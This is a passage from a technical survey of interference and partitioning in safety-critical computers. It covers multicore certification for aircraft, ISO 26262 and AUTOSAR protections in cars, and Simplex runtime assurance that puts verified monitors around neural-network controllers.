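Strong protection therefore requires a tight budget, which makes the other virtual machine spend time idle. Very short periods also add overhead because of the timer interrupts. The overhead on the regulated machine was 14.3% at a period of 1 µs, 2% at 2 µs and under 1% at 10 µs, while the Linux machine's running time varied by at most 0.2%.

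These are measurements of particular benchmarks on one board, so they do not establish a worst case for other software. H-MBR counts only accesses made by cores, not those that devices make directly. The researchers list graphics processors and AI accelerators as future work, along with combining reservation and cache colouring. SP-IMPact can configure both techniques together, but Costa and colleagues left reservation out of their experiments because colouring alone required 84 set-ups.

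Mutuel and colleagues distinguish between reducing, bounding and eliminating interference. Cache colouring reduces it. Budgets can bound it, provided engineers can show how long an access takes when every other core uses its full budget. Eliminating it means controlling access so that programs on different cores never use the shared resource at the same time. This gives the most predictable timing but often slows execution, because cores must wait their turn.

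### Timing in a robot controller

Yen and colleagues tested separation on a robot arm whose control loop runs 1,000 times a second. Their system, Jiao, uses the Jailhouse hypervisor to give the control software its own cores, memory and devices. They recorded network traffic for ten minutes with control and vision software running together, then replayed the same workload with the two separated. The chip had four Arm Cortex-A55 cores and a dedicated real-time core.

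| Deviation from the normal cycle time | Together | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| 99th percentile | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Largest | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | 0% |

Separation made this robot's timing much more regular, although the loop missed no cycles with or without it. More regular timing still matters when several joints have to move in step. The experiment compares a fully shared system with a fully separated one, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from dedicated cores and how much from less contention for memory.

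### The certification tasks

EASA published guidance on multicore processors in 2022 as AMC 20-193, and the FAA followed in January 2024 with AC 20-193, which has the same objectives. The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and some of the software, or the hardware containing the processor, is at Level A, B or C. It excludes interactions between cores that run identical software in lockstep to compare their outputs. It also excludes cores connected only by ordinary avionics data buses. EASA describes its version as one acceptable means of compliance, so a company may propose another.

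The company seeking approval has to do roughly the following:

1. **Plan.** Name the exact processor, the number of active cores and the software on them. Describe how programs will share resources, and list any features that change the system's behaviour while it runs.
2. **Configure.** Choose and record the settings that affect timing, such as clock speeds, cache allocation, interconnect priorities and active devices.
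3. **Identify interference channels.** Include channels between programs that exchange no data, since they may still share a cache or an interconnect.
4. **Mitigate.** Limit the interference and verify that the chosen method works. A channel that cannot affect the software in the final configuration needs no mitigation.
5. **Compare demand with capacity.** Allocate the processor's resources and verify that the programs' combined worst-case demands do not exceed what the processor and interconnect can supply.
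6. **Test in the final configuration.** Show that every program works correctly and finishes on time with all the software and hardware running. Testers also have to exercise the data and control connections between programs, including any shared memory.
7. **Handle failures.** Work out what failures inside the processor could do and contain them within the equipment, if necessary with a safety net outside the processor.

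Step 6 calls for the real chip because simulations are unlikely to reproduce its proprietary internal mechanisms accurately.

All these steps apply at Levels A and B. At Level C, the company can skip steps 5 and 7. It can also skip the interference analysis in steps 3 and 4 if the safety assessment does not require robust partitioning, but then it has to test all the programs together.

### Robust partitioning and separate verification

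The FAA defines an interference channel as "a platform property that may cause interference between software applications or tasks". Jean and colleagues count a path as a channel only after someone has observed interference on it that the equipment cannot tolerate. The FAA's broader definition is better for finding channels, because engineers have to list a suspicious path before they know whether it does any harm.

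On a multicore chip, robust partitioning has two parts. **Robust resource partitioning** has three conditions:

- No partition can contaminate the memory or input/output areas that hold another's code or data.
- No partition can consume more than its share of a common resource.
- If hardware that only one partition uses fails, the failure cannot harm the others.

**Robust time partitioning** means that no partition exceeds its allotted execution time on its cores, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. The task in the worked example satisfies this only if it finishes within 6 ms whatever the software on the other cores does, so a measurement of 5.6 ms with one particular program running on another core is not enough to establish it.

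A company that demonstrates both parts may verify each program and determine its worst-case execution time separately, without running all the other software on the other cores. On a multicore chip, this preserves much of the composability that DO-297 describes.

Without robust partitioning, a company may still verify a program separately if it has shown that interference affecting that program is absent or controlled. It must test every other program with all the software running together. A change to one program could alter the timing of the others.

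### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance assumes that each program stays on the core the system assigned it at start-up. It does not cover dynamic allocation, in which an operating system or hypervisor moves programs between cores during operation. Each move changes which programs run at the same time, and engineers may never have tested that combination. A system that switches among a few configurations may still qualify if engineers have approved each one beforehand.

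The guidance also leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core runs several streams of instructions at once and appears as several virtual cores. The FAA says that neither industry nor the authorities know enough about it to write certification guidance. EASA says it left the feature out because the issue is not specific to multicore processors, and adds that anyone who uses an excluded feature is still subject to the objectives. Both authorities expect anyone who uses multithreading to explain how they keep the system deterministic.

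### The safety net

A safety net is a set of protections designed on the assumption that part of the system will misbehave, whatever the cause. It may include a runtime monitor, which checks another component while it operates, and functions that avoid faults or restore normal operation. A May 2011 FAA report recommended this approach for complex chips whose design nobody can fully assure.

Deciding what should trigger the safety net is difficult. A monitor can easily detect a missed deadline, but only after the delay has happened, and interference may not be the cause. Hardware counters can give earlier warning by detecting unusual activity, but engineers would struggle to show that the counters cover every harmful case. Mutuel and colleagues conclude that no single external method fits well and recommend combining several.

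Jiao includes a protection of this kind, a separate partition that monitors regular signals from the control software, checks that commands stay within set limits, and can cut power to the motors or apply the brakes. This helps if the control software freezes. But the partition is part of the same hypervisor-based system as the software it supervises, so a fault in the shared hardware could disable both. For this reason, the FAA suggests a safety net independent of the multicore processor. Yen and colleagues tested timing but have not yet systematically injected faults to see how many their checks detect.

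### Too many combinations to test

Even a complete list of shared components leaves far too many combinations to test. Mutuel and colleagues count them with a formula in which c is the number of cores and devices that can start a transfer to or from their own memory, d is the number of direct memory access engines, and n is the number of memories and devices they can reach:

Number of combinations = (1 + n)^c × (1 + n²)^d − 1

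A core is either idle or using one of the n targets, so it has n + 1 possible states. A direct memory access engine is either idle or copying from one target to another, so it has n² + 1. The formula multiplies these counts and subtracts the one case in which everything is idle. With two cores, one engine and four targets, the result is 5² × 17 − 1 = 424. A twelve-core chip with a few more devices has more than 10¹⁶ combinations, and testing one per second would take about 340 million years.

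Engineers can reduce the number of combinations by forbidding some connections and by treating identical cores as interchangeable. They can also argue that a test with many active cores covers the same test with fewer, unless the chip changes its clock speed or mode between the two. They must still choose the type, size and timing of the accesses for each combination.

A common shortcut is to stress every path as hard as possible and add the worst delay to every program's estimated time as an allowance. This needs no knowledge of the real applications, but the allowance may be so large that the equipment can no longer do its job. The alternative is to test with programs that use memory roughly as the real ones do. Jean and colleagues describe a way to compare the test programs with the real ones by how heavily, and in what bursts, they load each resource. This allowance is smaller, but it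 is valid only while the real software keeps to that pattern. They also warn that a team without a clear rule for when to stop could keep adding tests indefinitely, and recommend agreeing on a rule with the authorities early.

### When researchers find a new channel

Most research on contention has dealt with the shared cache, the interconnect and main memory. In *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025) looked instead at the IOMMU, which earlier researchers had studied mainly for security. They used the ZCU104 board and first had to work out the IOMMU's design, because the manufacturer does not publish the details. They increased the number of memory pages that a device used until the address translations no longer fitted in the nearest store, and found that it holds 64 translations.

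They then had one device make 16-byte transfers while a virtual machine used eight other transfer channels to compete for translations. The average transfer time rose from about 185 ns to 272 ns, and the worst slowdown across the tests was 1.79 times. With the IOMMU turned off, the same competition added only about 5% to the average, so most of the delay came from translation. The added delay was roughly 100 ns whatever the transfer size, so it cut the throughput of 16-byte transfers by about a third but made almost no difference at 4 KB. The researchers suggest giving important devices priority or dividing up the stored translations, but have not tested either.

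A company's list of channels is therefore only as complete as its knowledge of the chip. Gaps matter most for robust time partitioning, which has to hold whatever the other cores do. A missing channel can undermine the claim of robust partitioning and every separate verification that relied on it. The FAA expects the company to treat any channel it discovers during a project as if it had been on the original list, but that instruction does not cover channels discovered after the project ends.

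A system with a new channel may still be safe, since the channel's effect may be small compared with the available margin. In the worked example, the regulated task has 0.4 ms to spare. If it also had to wait for 1,000 small device transfers, each 100 ns slower than expected, it would lose 0.1 ms and still finish on time. With 4,000 such transfers, it would have no margin left. Tests of the complete system can reveal such a delay even if nobody knows its source, but only if they include the combination of activity that causes it.

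Security research is a good place to look for channels that engineers have missed. Attackers had already extracted information by timing the IOMMU's shared translations, which is possible only because one device's activity affects another's timing. Engineers can also remove some undiscovered channels by disabling features they do not need.

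## Showing freedom from interference in a car

Engineers who partition an aircraft computer try to keep each function's behaviour the same whatever the others do. ISO 26262 sets a narrower goal for cars, because freedom from interference rules out only failures that would spread and violate a safety requirement. For example, a media player may slow down the navigation display as long as it cannot delay the brakes.

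### The coexistence rule

According to AUTOSAR (2024), ISO 26262 gives developers two options when software components with different ASILs share a computer. They can develop all the software to the highest ASIL present, or ensure that lower-rated components do not interfere with higher-rated ones. AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes a standard software architecture for electronic control units (ECUs), the computers that run a car's functions.

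ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics manufacturers' association, recommends developing all the software to the highest ASIL when most of it is safety-related. Developers then don't have to design partitions, and protection adds no run-time overhead. But bought-in software is hard to include, because its buyers often don't know how the supplier developed it. Even ASIL D software may also contain errors, and these can still spread.

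Mixing levels on one computer makes more sense when the safety-related part is small. Separating the levels adds complexity and running time, and the separating mechanism itself must meet the highest level of any software on the computer, as on an aircraft.

ZVEI accepts an argument for freedom from interference if it shows that the system either prevents interference or detects it and limits its effects in time. Detection is enough only if the car stays safe in its degraded state. For example, the software can switch off a parking aid that receives corrupted data at walking pace, but switching off power steering in a bend may be more dangerous than the original fault.

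### Cascading and common-cause failures

A cascading failure starts in one element and makes another fail, as when a media player overwrites the brake controller's memory. In a common-cause failure, a single event makes two elements fail directly, as when a voltage drop resets both. Engineers call both kinds dependent failures. Freedom from interference means the absence of harmful cascading failures, and independence also requires the absence of harmful common-cause failures.

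ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* has separate clauses for coexistence and ASIL decomposition, which people easily confuse. Coexistence concerns elements that merely share a computer, and requires freedom from interference. In decomposition, developers split one safety requirement into redundant requirements on separate elements, each sufficient by itself, so that they can develop at least one element to a lower ASIL. Decomposition requires independence, because redundancy gives no protection when both elements fail together.

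AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) illustrates decomposition with a self-driving function rated ASIL D. Two computers can each carry the function at ASIL B(D), where the letter in brackets records the original level. Alternatively, a QM(D) computer can drive while an ASIL D(D) computer checks it. If the two ASIL B(D) computers get the car's speed from the same sensor, the decomposition is invalid, because a faulty sensor would give both the wrong speed even if they were perfectly protected from each other.

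Under ZVEI's version of the coexistence rule, freedom from interference does not require separation between elements of the same ASIL. AUTOSAR's newer document extends the rule to these elements, especially decomposed ones. AUTOSAR's stricter version is safer for redundant elements, since one ASIL B(D) computer that can disable the other is a poor backup.

Engineers search for such connections through dependent failure analysis. For each pair of elements whose separation the safety argument relies on, they list what the two share and work out whether a fault could pass between them or affect both. Where it could, they add a safety measure or change the design. AUTOSAR lists the operating system and drivers as a possible common cause, because they may run in privileged mode beneath every application. Heat is another, since one overworked core can make the chip shut down.

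ZVEI adds that probability-based risk scores, which engineers use for hardware that wears out, do not suit software. A software fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't, so every failure that would violate one needs a safety measure. In ZVEI's example, the software for a steering-column lock has eight possible failures, three of which could lock the steering while the car is moving.

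AUTOSAR supplies protective mechanisms but does not perform this analysis for its users. It warns that "it is still possible to build unsafe systems" with these mechanisms.

### The fault groups in Annex D

Annex D of Part 6, the software part of ISO 26262, gives examples of faults that cause interference. AUTOSAR sorts them into four groups (memory, timing, execution, and exchange of information), although timing and execution share one list of faults.

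| Group | Faults | AUTOSAR measures |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Corrupted content; access to another element's memory; inconsistent data, for example from an update during a read; stack overflow or underflow | Memory partitioning |
| Timing and execution | Blocked execution; deadlock; livelock; wrong allocation of execution time; wrong synchronisation between elements | Operating-system time budgets; alive, deadline and logical supervision |
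| Exchange of information | Repetition; loss; delay; insertion; masquerading or wrong addressing; wrong order; corruption; different data sent to different receivers; data that reaches only some receivers; a blocked channel | End-to-end protection |

In a deadlock, tasks wait for each other forever. In a livelock, they keep running but make no progress. Masquerading means that a receiver accepts a message as coming from a sender that did not send it.

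### Memory partitioning

AUTOSAR's Classic Platform, its architecture for microcontrollers, separates memory by OS-Application. An OS-Application is a group of tasks, interrupt routines and other operating-system objects that share a partition. Each software component belongs to exactly one OS-Application. The memory protection unit (MPU) checks each memory access, like the MMU on an aircraft computer, but doesn't translate addresses. When the MPU blocks an access, the operating system carries out a response the developers chose in advance. AUTOSAR has since dropped the option of restarting a single partition.

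The protection has several documented gaps:

- Components in the same OS-Application can overwrite each other's memory, so developers should not put different ASILs in one. Protection between tasks inside an OS-Application is optional, and some operating systems do not offer it.
- A trusted OS-Application may run in privileged mode with unrestricted access to memory. In one layout that AUTOSAR describes, all the drivers and communication services run this way, so a fault in any of them could damage every partition.
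- An MPU built into one core checks only that core. Other cores and direct memory access need their own protection.
- Reading can also do harm. On some devices, reading an address acknowledges an interrupt, so developers have to restrict reads as well as writes.

ZVEI describes cheaper methods that are often sufficient for ASIL A or B. A program can store a value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, so 01100100 is paired with 10011011. If faulty code overwrites one copy, the two are no longer inverses. This check detects the damage but does not prevent it, and ASIL C and D projects typically need an MPU. Developers can also catch some interference before the car runs by listing the ASIL functions and data that QM code may use. The linker, which joins the pieces of a program, then reports any other reference as an error.

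### Time budgets

The Classic Platform schedules tasks by fixed priority, so a task can miss its deadline because a higher-priority task ran too long. Suppose a brake task needs 2 ms and has to finish within 10 ms. A higher-priority task that normally takes 3 ms gets stuck and runs for 9 ms, so the brake task finishes at 11 ms. An operating system that checked only deadlines would identify the brake task as the faulty one.

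AUTOSAR's operating system instead limits the causes of delay:

- **Execution budget:** the longest a task or interrupt routine may run.
- **Lock budget:** the longest it may hold a shared resource or keep interrupts switched off.
- **Time frame:** the shortest interval allowed between two activations of a task or two arrivals of an interrupt.

If the stuck task has an execution budget of 3 ms, the operating system stops it at 3 ms, and the brake task can finish at about 5 ms.

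The limits do not cover everything. Trusted OS-Applications may run without them, and Category 1 interrupts bypass the operating system. On a multicore chip, contention for memory could make a healthy task exceed its own budget, and the operating system would then stop that task rather than the one causing the contention.

### Supervision with checkpoints

Budgets do not show whether a program runs its steps in the right order. To check the order, developers insert checkpoints, which are calls that notify the Watchdog Manager module when the program reaches a given place. The module offers three kinds of supervision.

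Alive supervision counts how often a repeating program reaches its checkpoint and reports a fault if the count is too high or too low. Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints. It compares that time with the limit only when the program reaches the second checkpoint, so it detects a step that takes too long but misses one that never ends. In repeating code, developers can detect a step that never ends by adding alive supervision to the second checkpoint, because the missing signal lowers the count. This does not work for code that runs only occasionally, because it has no expected count.

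Logical supervision checks whether a program reaches its checkpoints in a permitted order. It could detect a loop like the one on Magellan, which kept resetting the watchdog and did nothing else, if the skipped work contained checkpoints. With a single checkpoint at the start of a program, the Watchdog Manager can detect only that the program has started again. More checkpoints catch more faults but make the configuration large and complicated. The Watchdog Manager also tracks only one instance of a sequence at a time, so it cannot apply logical supervision to code that runs concurrently.

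After a failed check, the Watchdog Manager can notify the program so that the program can recover, or it can reset the microcontroller. It can also stop signalling a separate hardware watchdog, which then forces a reset. Resetting a brake controller briefly disables the brakes' electronic functions, so the safety analysis has to cover the reset as well as the fault.

### One speed value through end-to-end protection

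Messages between components pass through several layers of software and often a network, any of which may damage them. In end-to-end protection, the sender adds control data that the receiver checks to detect faults along the way.

AUTOSAR offers several formats, called profiles. In Profile 1, the sender adds an 8-bit checksum and a 4-bit counter that goes up with each message. It calculates the checksum from the data, the counter and a 16-bit Data ID that identifies the sending port. The sender does not transmit the ID. The receiver already knows which ID to expect and uses it to recalculate the checksum.

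Suppose a sender transmits the car's speed every 20 ms. The receiver has just accepted 100 km/h with counter 6 and expects counter 7 next.

| What happens | What the receiver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interference on the cable changes the speed | The checksum does not match | Corruption detected |
| The previous message arrives again | The counter is still 6 | Repetition detected |
| Message 7 disappears and message 8 arrives | The counter has skipped a number | Loss detected |
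| Message 7 is late | The counter is still 6 when the time limit expires | Timeout |
| A message with another Data ID arrives | The checksum usually does not match | Wrong sender usually detected |
| The sender miscalculates the speed as 0 km/h | The counter is 7 and the checksum matches | Receiver accepts 0 km/h |

The last message passes because the sender made its mistake before adding the control data, so the checksum matches the wrong number. A digital signature on a software release has the same limitation. It shows who signed the program and that nobody has changed it since, but a faulty program can still have a valid signature.

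The software in ZVEI's steering-column lock locks the steering only when the speed signal indicates that the car is stationary, so a false zero could make it lock the steering while the car is moving. ZVEI therefore requires the software to pass on a speed of zero only after a successful end-to-end check. It also requires a speed signal developed to ASIL D at the source, because the check cannot correct a bad sensor or a faulty calculation.

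A plausibility check can catch some wrong values. ZVEI gives the example of a speed reading that falls from 100 km/h to zero in 20 ms. Even braking at 1 g would reduce the speed by only about 0.7 km/h in that time. But if the sensor is stuck at zero from the moment the driver starts the car, the value never jumps, so comparing it with earlier values won't reveal the fault. The receiver would need a second source, such as another wheel sensor.

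Steady delays can also go undetected, because AUTOSAR's profiles contain no time stamps. If every message waits 200 ms in a queue from the start, the messages still arrive in order and at the normal rate. During braking at 8 m/s², the speed the receiver gets would be almost 6 km/h too high. An expiry time of the kind Kopetz proposed would reveal the delay, as long as the sender's and receiver's clocks were synchronized.

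The checksum in Profile 1 has only 256 possible values, so a randomly scrambled message has about a 1 in 256 chance of passing. Some Data IDs also produce the same checksum, which lets a misdirected message through if its counter and length fit. Developers can avoid such overlaps, but then they have only 255 IDs. Profile 4 has a 32-bit checksum and a 16-bit counter, and it suits messages of up to 4 kB at ASIL D. Developers still have to show that their chosen profile detects enough errors on their network.

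Where the sender adds the control data affects which software must be reliable. In an older method, the protection wrapper, each component added the data before handing over the message, so the software carrying the message did not have to be reliable. AUTOSAR is replacing the wrapper with a standard transformer inside the runtime environment, the layer that connects components. The transformer needs less custom code, but developers can use it only if the runtime environment is reliable.

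### Central vehicle computers

Carmakers are moving functions from many ECUs, sometimes 100 or more, onto a few powerful central computers. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of how to combine software of different ASILs on these machines. It covers only peer-reviewed work found in one database and published by the end of 2024. Because carmakers publish little about their designs, the review is a better guide to researchers' proposals than to the designs used in current cars.

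Many of the proposed designs use a hypervisor. A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, whereas a type 2 hypervisor runs on an ordinary operating system and may fail if that system crashes. Mauser and colleagues conclude that type 1 gives the strongest freedom from interference. In one design, a real-time operating system controls the actuators while Linux runs object detection. Some designs also run applications in containers, which are lighter packages that share an operating system, and rely on the hypervisor for stronger separation.

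Virtualisation does not guarantee isolation in time, although some of the literature says it guarantees isolation in both space and time. Under the Bao hypervisor, memory contention made a benchmark take more than twice as long. Permanently assigning cores and private caches makes timing more predictable but leaves capacity idle when a function has little to do. Several researchers propose reassigning cores as driving conditions change, which would raise the same verification problem as dynamic allocation on aircraft.

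Virtual machines must also exchange data, and each connection weakens the separation between them. One proposal in the review uses data containers that one side can write to and the other can only read. A map application could then read the car's speed but not change it.

Communication is becoming less predictable too. On the Classic Platform, engineers fix the connections between components in advance. The newer Adaptive Platform, which AUTOSAR introduced in 2017 for high-performance processors, lets applications offer and subscribe to services. This makes it easier to add software after the car is sold, but makes message timing less certain. Network schedulers can reduce the uncertainty by reserving bandwidth or giving traffic fixed time slots, and one study recommends combining both methods.

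AUTOSAR's Adaptive Platform is designed to run applications from QM to ASIL D in one partition without interference between them. It relies on an operating system that gives each application a separate process, with an MMU to protect its memory. If an infotainment system runs in another partition, the car still needs freedom from interference between the partitions, but AUTOSAR leaves that outside the platform's scope. The integrator has to provide it, for example with a hypervisor. AUTOSAR also cautions that timing predictions for high-performance processors may be very inaccurate, which makes tight time budgets hard to justify.

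In *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform*, Jain (2025) considers a similar set of protections: an ASIL-compliant hypervisor, memory partitioning, and Platform Health Management, which supervises applications as they run. Jain finds that these mechanisms leave problems unsolved in live projects.

Centralisation also complicates the safety analysis. Ward (2024), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, notes that ISO 26262 was written with separate systems in mind, such as braking or steering, and treats each as an "item". When braking and steering run on one computer, engineers have to decide where one item ends and the next begins before they can list what the two share.

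### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which contains the fault groups, is still in force. ISO reviewed this second edition in 2024 and confirmed it without changes.

A third edition is in preparation, and its parts are at different stages. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of its *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which includes the rules on confidence in software tools. On the same day, it opened a ballot on Part 5, which covers hardware (ISO, 2026). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026), which contains the coexistence and dependent-failure rules, was at its second working draft when comments closed on 3 March 2026. Ward expected ISO to publish the new edition in the last quarter of 2027.

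## Placing a learned component beside safety-critical software

A neural network can cause an accident even if its partition works perfectly. If a network that drives a car commands full speed towards a wall, the command still reaches the motor through a permitted port. End-to-end protection has a similar limit, since it accepts a wrong speed in a correctly packaged message. Engineers therefore also need to check the network's outputs.

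With conventional software, developers reduce this danger by verifying the sender. That is much harder for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data rather than written requirements. Testers of ordinary flight software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so full coverage proves almost nothing. Developers can instead treat the network as untrustworthy and put a verified check between it and the actuators.

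### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, with a design named the Simplex architecture. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. In a system with a learned controller, one control cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. Trusted software reads the sensors and works out the system's state, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle.
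2. The learned controller proposes a command. A fallback controller, built with simple and well-understood methods, stands ready with its own.
3. A runtime monitor applies a switching rule, which determines whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if the learned controller stayed in charge for now.
4. If it could, the learned controller's command goes to the actuators. If it could not, or if no command arrives in time, the fallback's command goes instead.
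5. After a switch, the monitor gives control back only when the system is well inside the safe region. Otherwise the two controllers might alternate rapidly and destabilise the system.

The learned controller can then have a lower assurance level than the monitor, the fallback and the switch. Those three need the level required for the worst failure of the whole function, and a partition to protect them from the learned controller. The safety net that the FAA suggests for multicore processors applies the same idea to a chip that nobody can fully analyse.

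### The condition for safety

Everything depends on switching early enough. Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the fallback can keep the system out of danger if it takes over immediately. Let δ be the longest time that can pass before the fallback's commands take effect. The monitor may leave the learned controller in charge in state x only if

Reach(x, δ) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, δ) contains every state the system could get to from x within the time δ, whatever the learned controller commands. In words, from every state in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, the fallback must still be able to recover. It is not enough that nothing has gone wrong yet. A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but no controller can save it.

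The condition does not depend on how good the network is. A poor network causes frequent switches but no accidents, as long as engineers have R, δ and the measured state right. If any of these is wrong, accidents can happen even with an excellent network, though less often.

### A braking example

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

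v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

where v is the speed and b the braking rate. Detection and switching take 0.2 s, during which the car covers another 4 m at constant speed. The monitor must therefore switch at a gap of 44 m or more. If it waited until 30 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s even though the fallback braked perfectly.

The figure of 44 m assumes exact measurements and a learned controller that holds its speed during the delay. Without those assumptions, the monitor must switch at a measured gap of at least

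e + vδ + ½aδ² + (v + aδ)² / 2b

Here e is the maximum amount by which the sensor may overstate the gap, v is the highest speed consistent with the speed reading, and a is the maximum acceleration the learned controller can command.

| Condition | Switch at |
|---|---|
| Exact measurements, constant speed | 44.0 m |
| Sensor may overstate the gap by 2 m | 46.0 m |
| True speed may be 0.5 m/s above the reading | 46.1 m |
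| Learned controller may accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay | 46.5 m |
| All three together | 50.7 m |
| Exact measurements, constant speed, but a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s² | 70.7 m |

The delay must include the wait for the monitor's next check, so the monitor depends on temporal partitioning to act in time. If memory traffic from the neural network slowed the monitor and increased the delay from 0.2 s to 0.5 s, the car would travel another 6 m before braking. A monitor set to switch at 44 m would then act too late, even though its own code had not changed.

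### A pendulum and a rover

Hypervisors and Simplex work well together because the hypervisor provides the partition and Simplex provides the check. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) combined them on a single chip in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Their type 1 hypervisor, CLARE, can divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, the two defences against contention that researchers also tested on Bao. It ran two virtual machines, a "safe" one for the critical functions and a "rich" one for the neural network.

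| | Safe virtual machine | Rich virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Sensing, motor control, fallback and monitor, on a real-time operating system | Neural network, on Linux |
| Rover | Lidar processing, motor control, fallback and monitor, on a stripped-down Linux with no internet access | Neural network, camera and internet connection, on ordinary Linux |

The pendulum is a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm, and the controller has to keep it upright. The rich machine has no direct access to the sensors or the motor. It receives the pendulum's state through one port and returns a command through another.

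The monitor decides when to switch using an ellipsoid that approximates the set of recoverable states. It calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where x lists the two angles and their rates of change and P is a fixed matrix. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only after the index has dropped below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched to the fallback, and the fallback brought it back towards balance.

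This monitor does not quite meet the condition for safety because it checks only the present state, and a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state too. A bad command issued just inside the boundary could move the pole beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out the prediction because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. They never saw such a failure in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable state inside it, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

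Timing was also tight. The slowest of 10,000 round trips through the neural network took 3.976 ms of the 4 ms control period. A late output would not necessarily topple the pole, because the monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh.

The rover had to drive along a corridor about 20 m long without hitting the walls or any obstacles. Its dynamics are harder to capture in equations, so the researchers defined three zones by the distance to the nearest object. The fallback limits speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The team tried three kinds of trouble:

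- With the network's output fixed near the top speed of 3 m/s and the rover facing a wall or obstacle, the zones slowed it in time to avoid a collision.
- When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle.
- When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved through the corridor at up to 2 m/s. The zones repeatedly cut its speed, and it reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop.

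These are demonstrations without failure rates, and the attack exposes a weakness in the design. The researchers made the side zones small because wider ones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's output limit of 1 m/s, but that limit was part of the untrusted component, and the simulated attack removed it. One successful run at twice the speed is weak evidence that the side zones are wide enough.

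The rover's safe machine is also complex. It runs Linux and ROS 2, a large set of robotics software that the researchers say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Verifying both to a high assurance level would be very difficult, so the pendulum is the better model for a critical system.

### Letting the monitor use the network's output

A safety monitor with limited information about its surroundings has to act conservatively. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, the safety layer finds obstacles with a lidar and a geometric algorithm instead of a neural network. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake hard for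 a car parked safely to one side.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information in both directions to reduce this caution.

When the learned planner issues an unsafe command, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the command violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The planner can then propose one alternative. If the alternative passes the check, the car follows it; otherwise, the fallback brakes. This is as safe as ordinary Simplex because every command that reaches the actuators has either passed the verified check or come from the fallback.

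The opposite direction is more controversial. The safety layer uses the neural network's lane-marking positions to grade obstacles. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues, citing ISO 26262 and DO-178C, state that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverifiable information. They argue that using it is acceptable if the function that supplies it is independent of the one the safety layer guards, meaning that neither function's output feeds into the other.

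Their fault model shows how this affects the risk of an unsafe driving plan. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads to an unsafe plan, f₂ the probability that an uncaught obstacle-detection fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane-detection fault corrupts the safety layer. If only obstacle detection fails, both Simplex designs prevent the accident. The table gives the probability of an unsafe plan when both functions fail, with invented values in the last column.

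| Design | Probability of an unsafe plan | If f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.60 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.40 |

Bansal and colleagues reply that the original guarantee never covered double failures. A car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, like a car with faulty brakes. This is true, but if lane detection failed, Perception Simplex would still stop for an obstacle straight ahead, whereas the new design might place that obstacle in the next lane and drive on.

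How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together, which could easily happen in the test system. A single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar. Neither output feeds into the other, which satisfies the paper's definition of independence. But ISO 26262 also requires the absence of harmful common-cause failures, and glare on the camera or a flaw in the shared network could corrupt both outputs at once. The paper also proves that the safety layer must not use a function that feeds into obstacle detection. The shared parts of the network are such a function, and their faults can reach the safety layer through the lane estimates, so the design weakens independence. A separately developed lane detector with its own sensor would make the argument for independence much stronger.

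The researchers measured the benefit but did not test this risk. They used a driving simulator with stationary obstacles, clear weather and working sensors, and simulated a missed obstacle by replaying the network's commands from an empty road. They ran each configuration ten times.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
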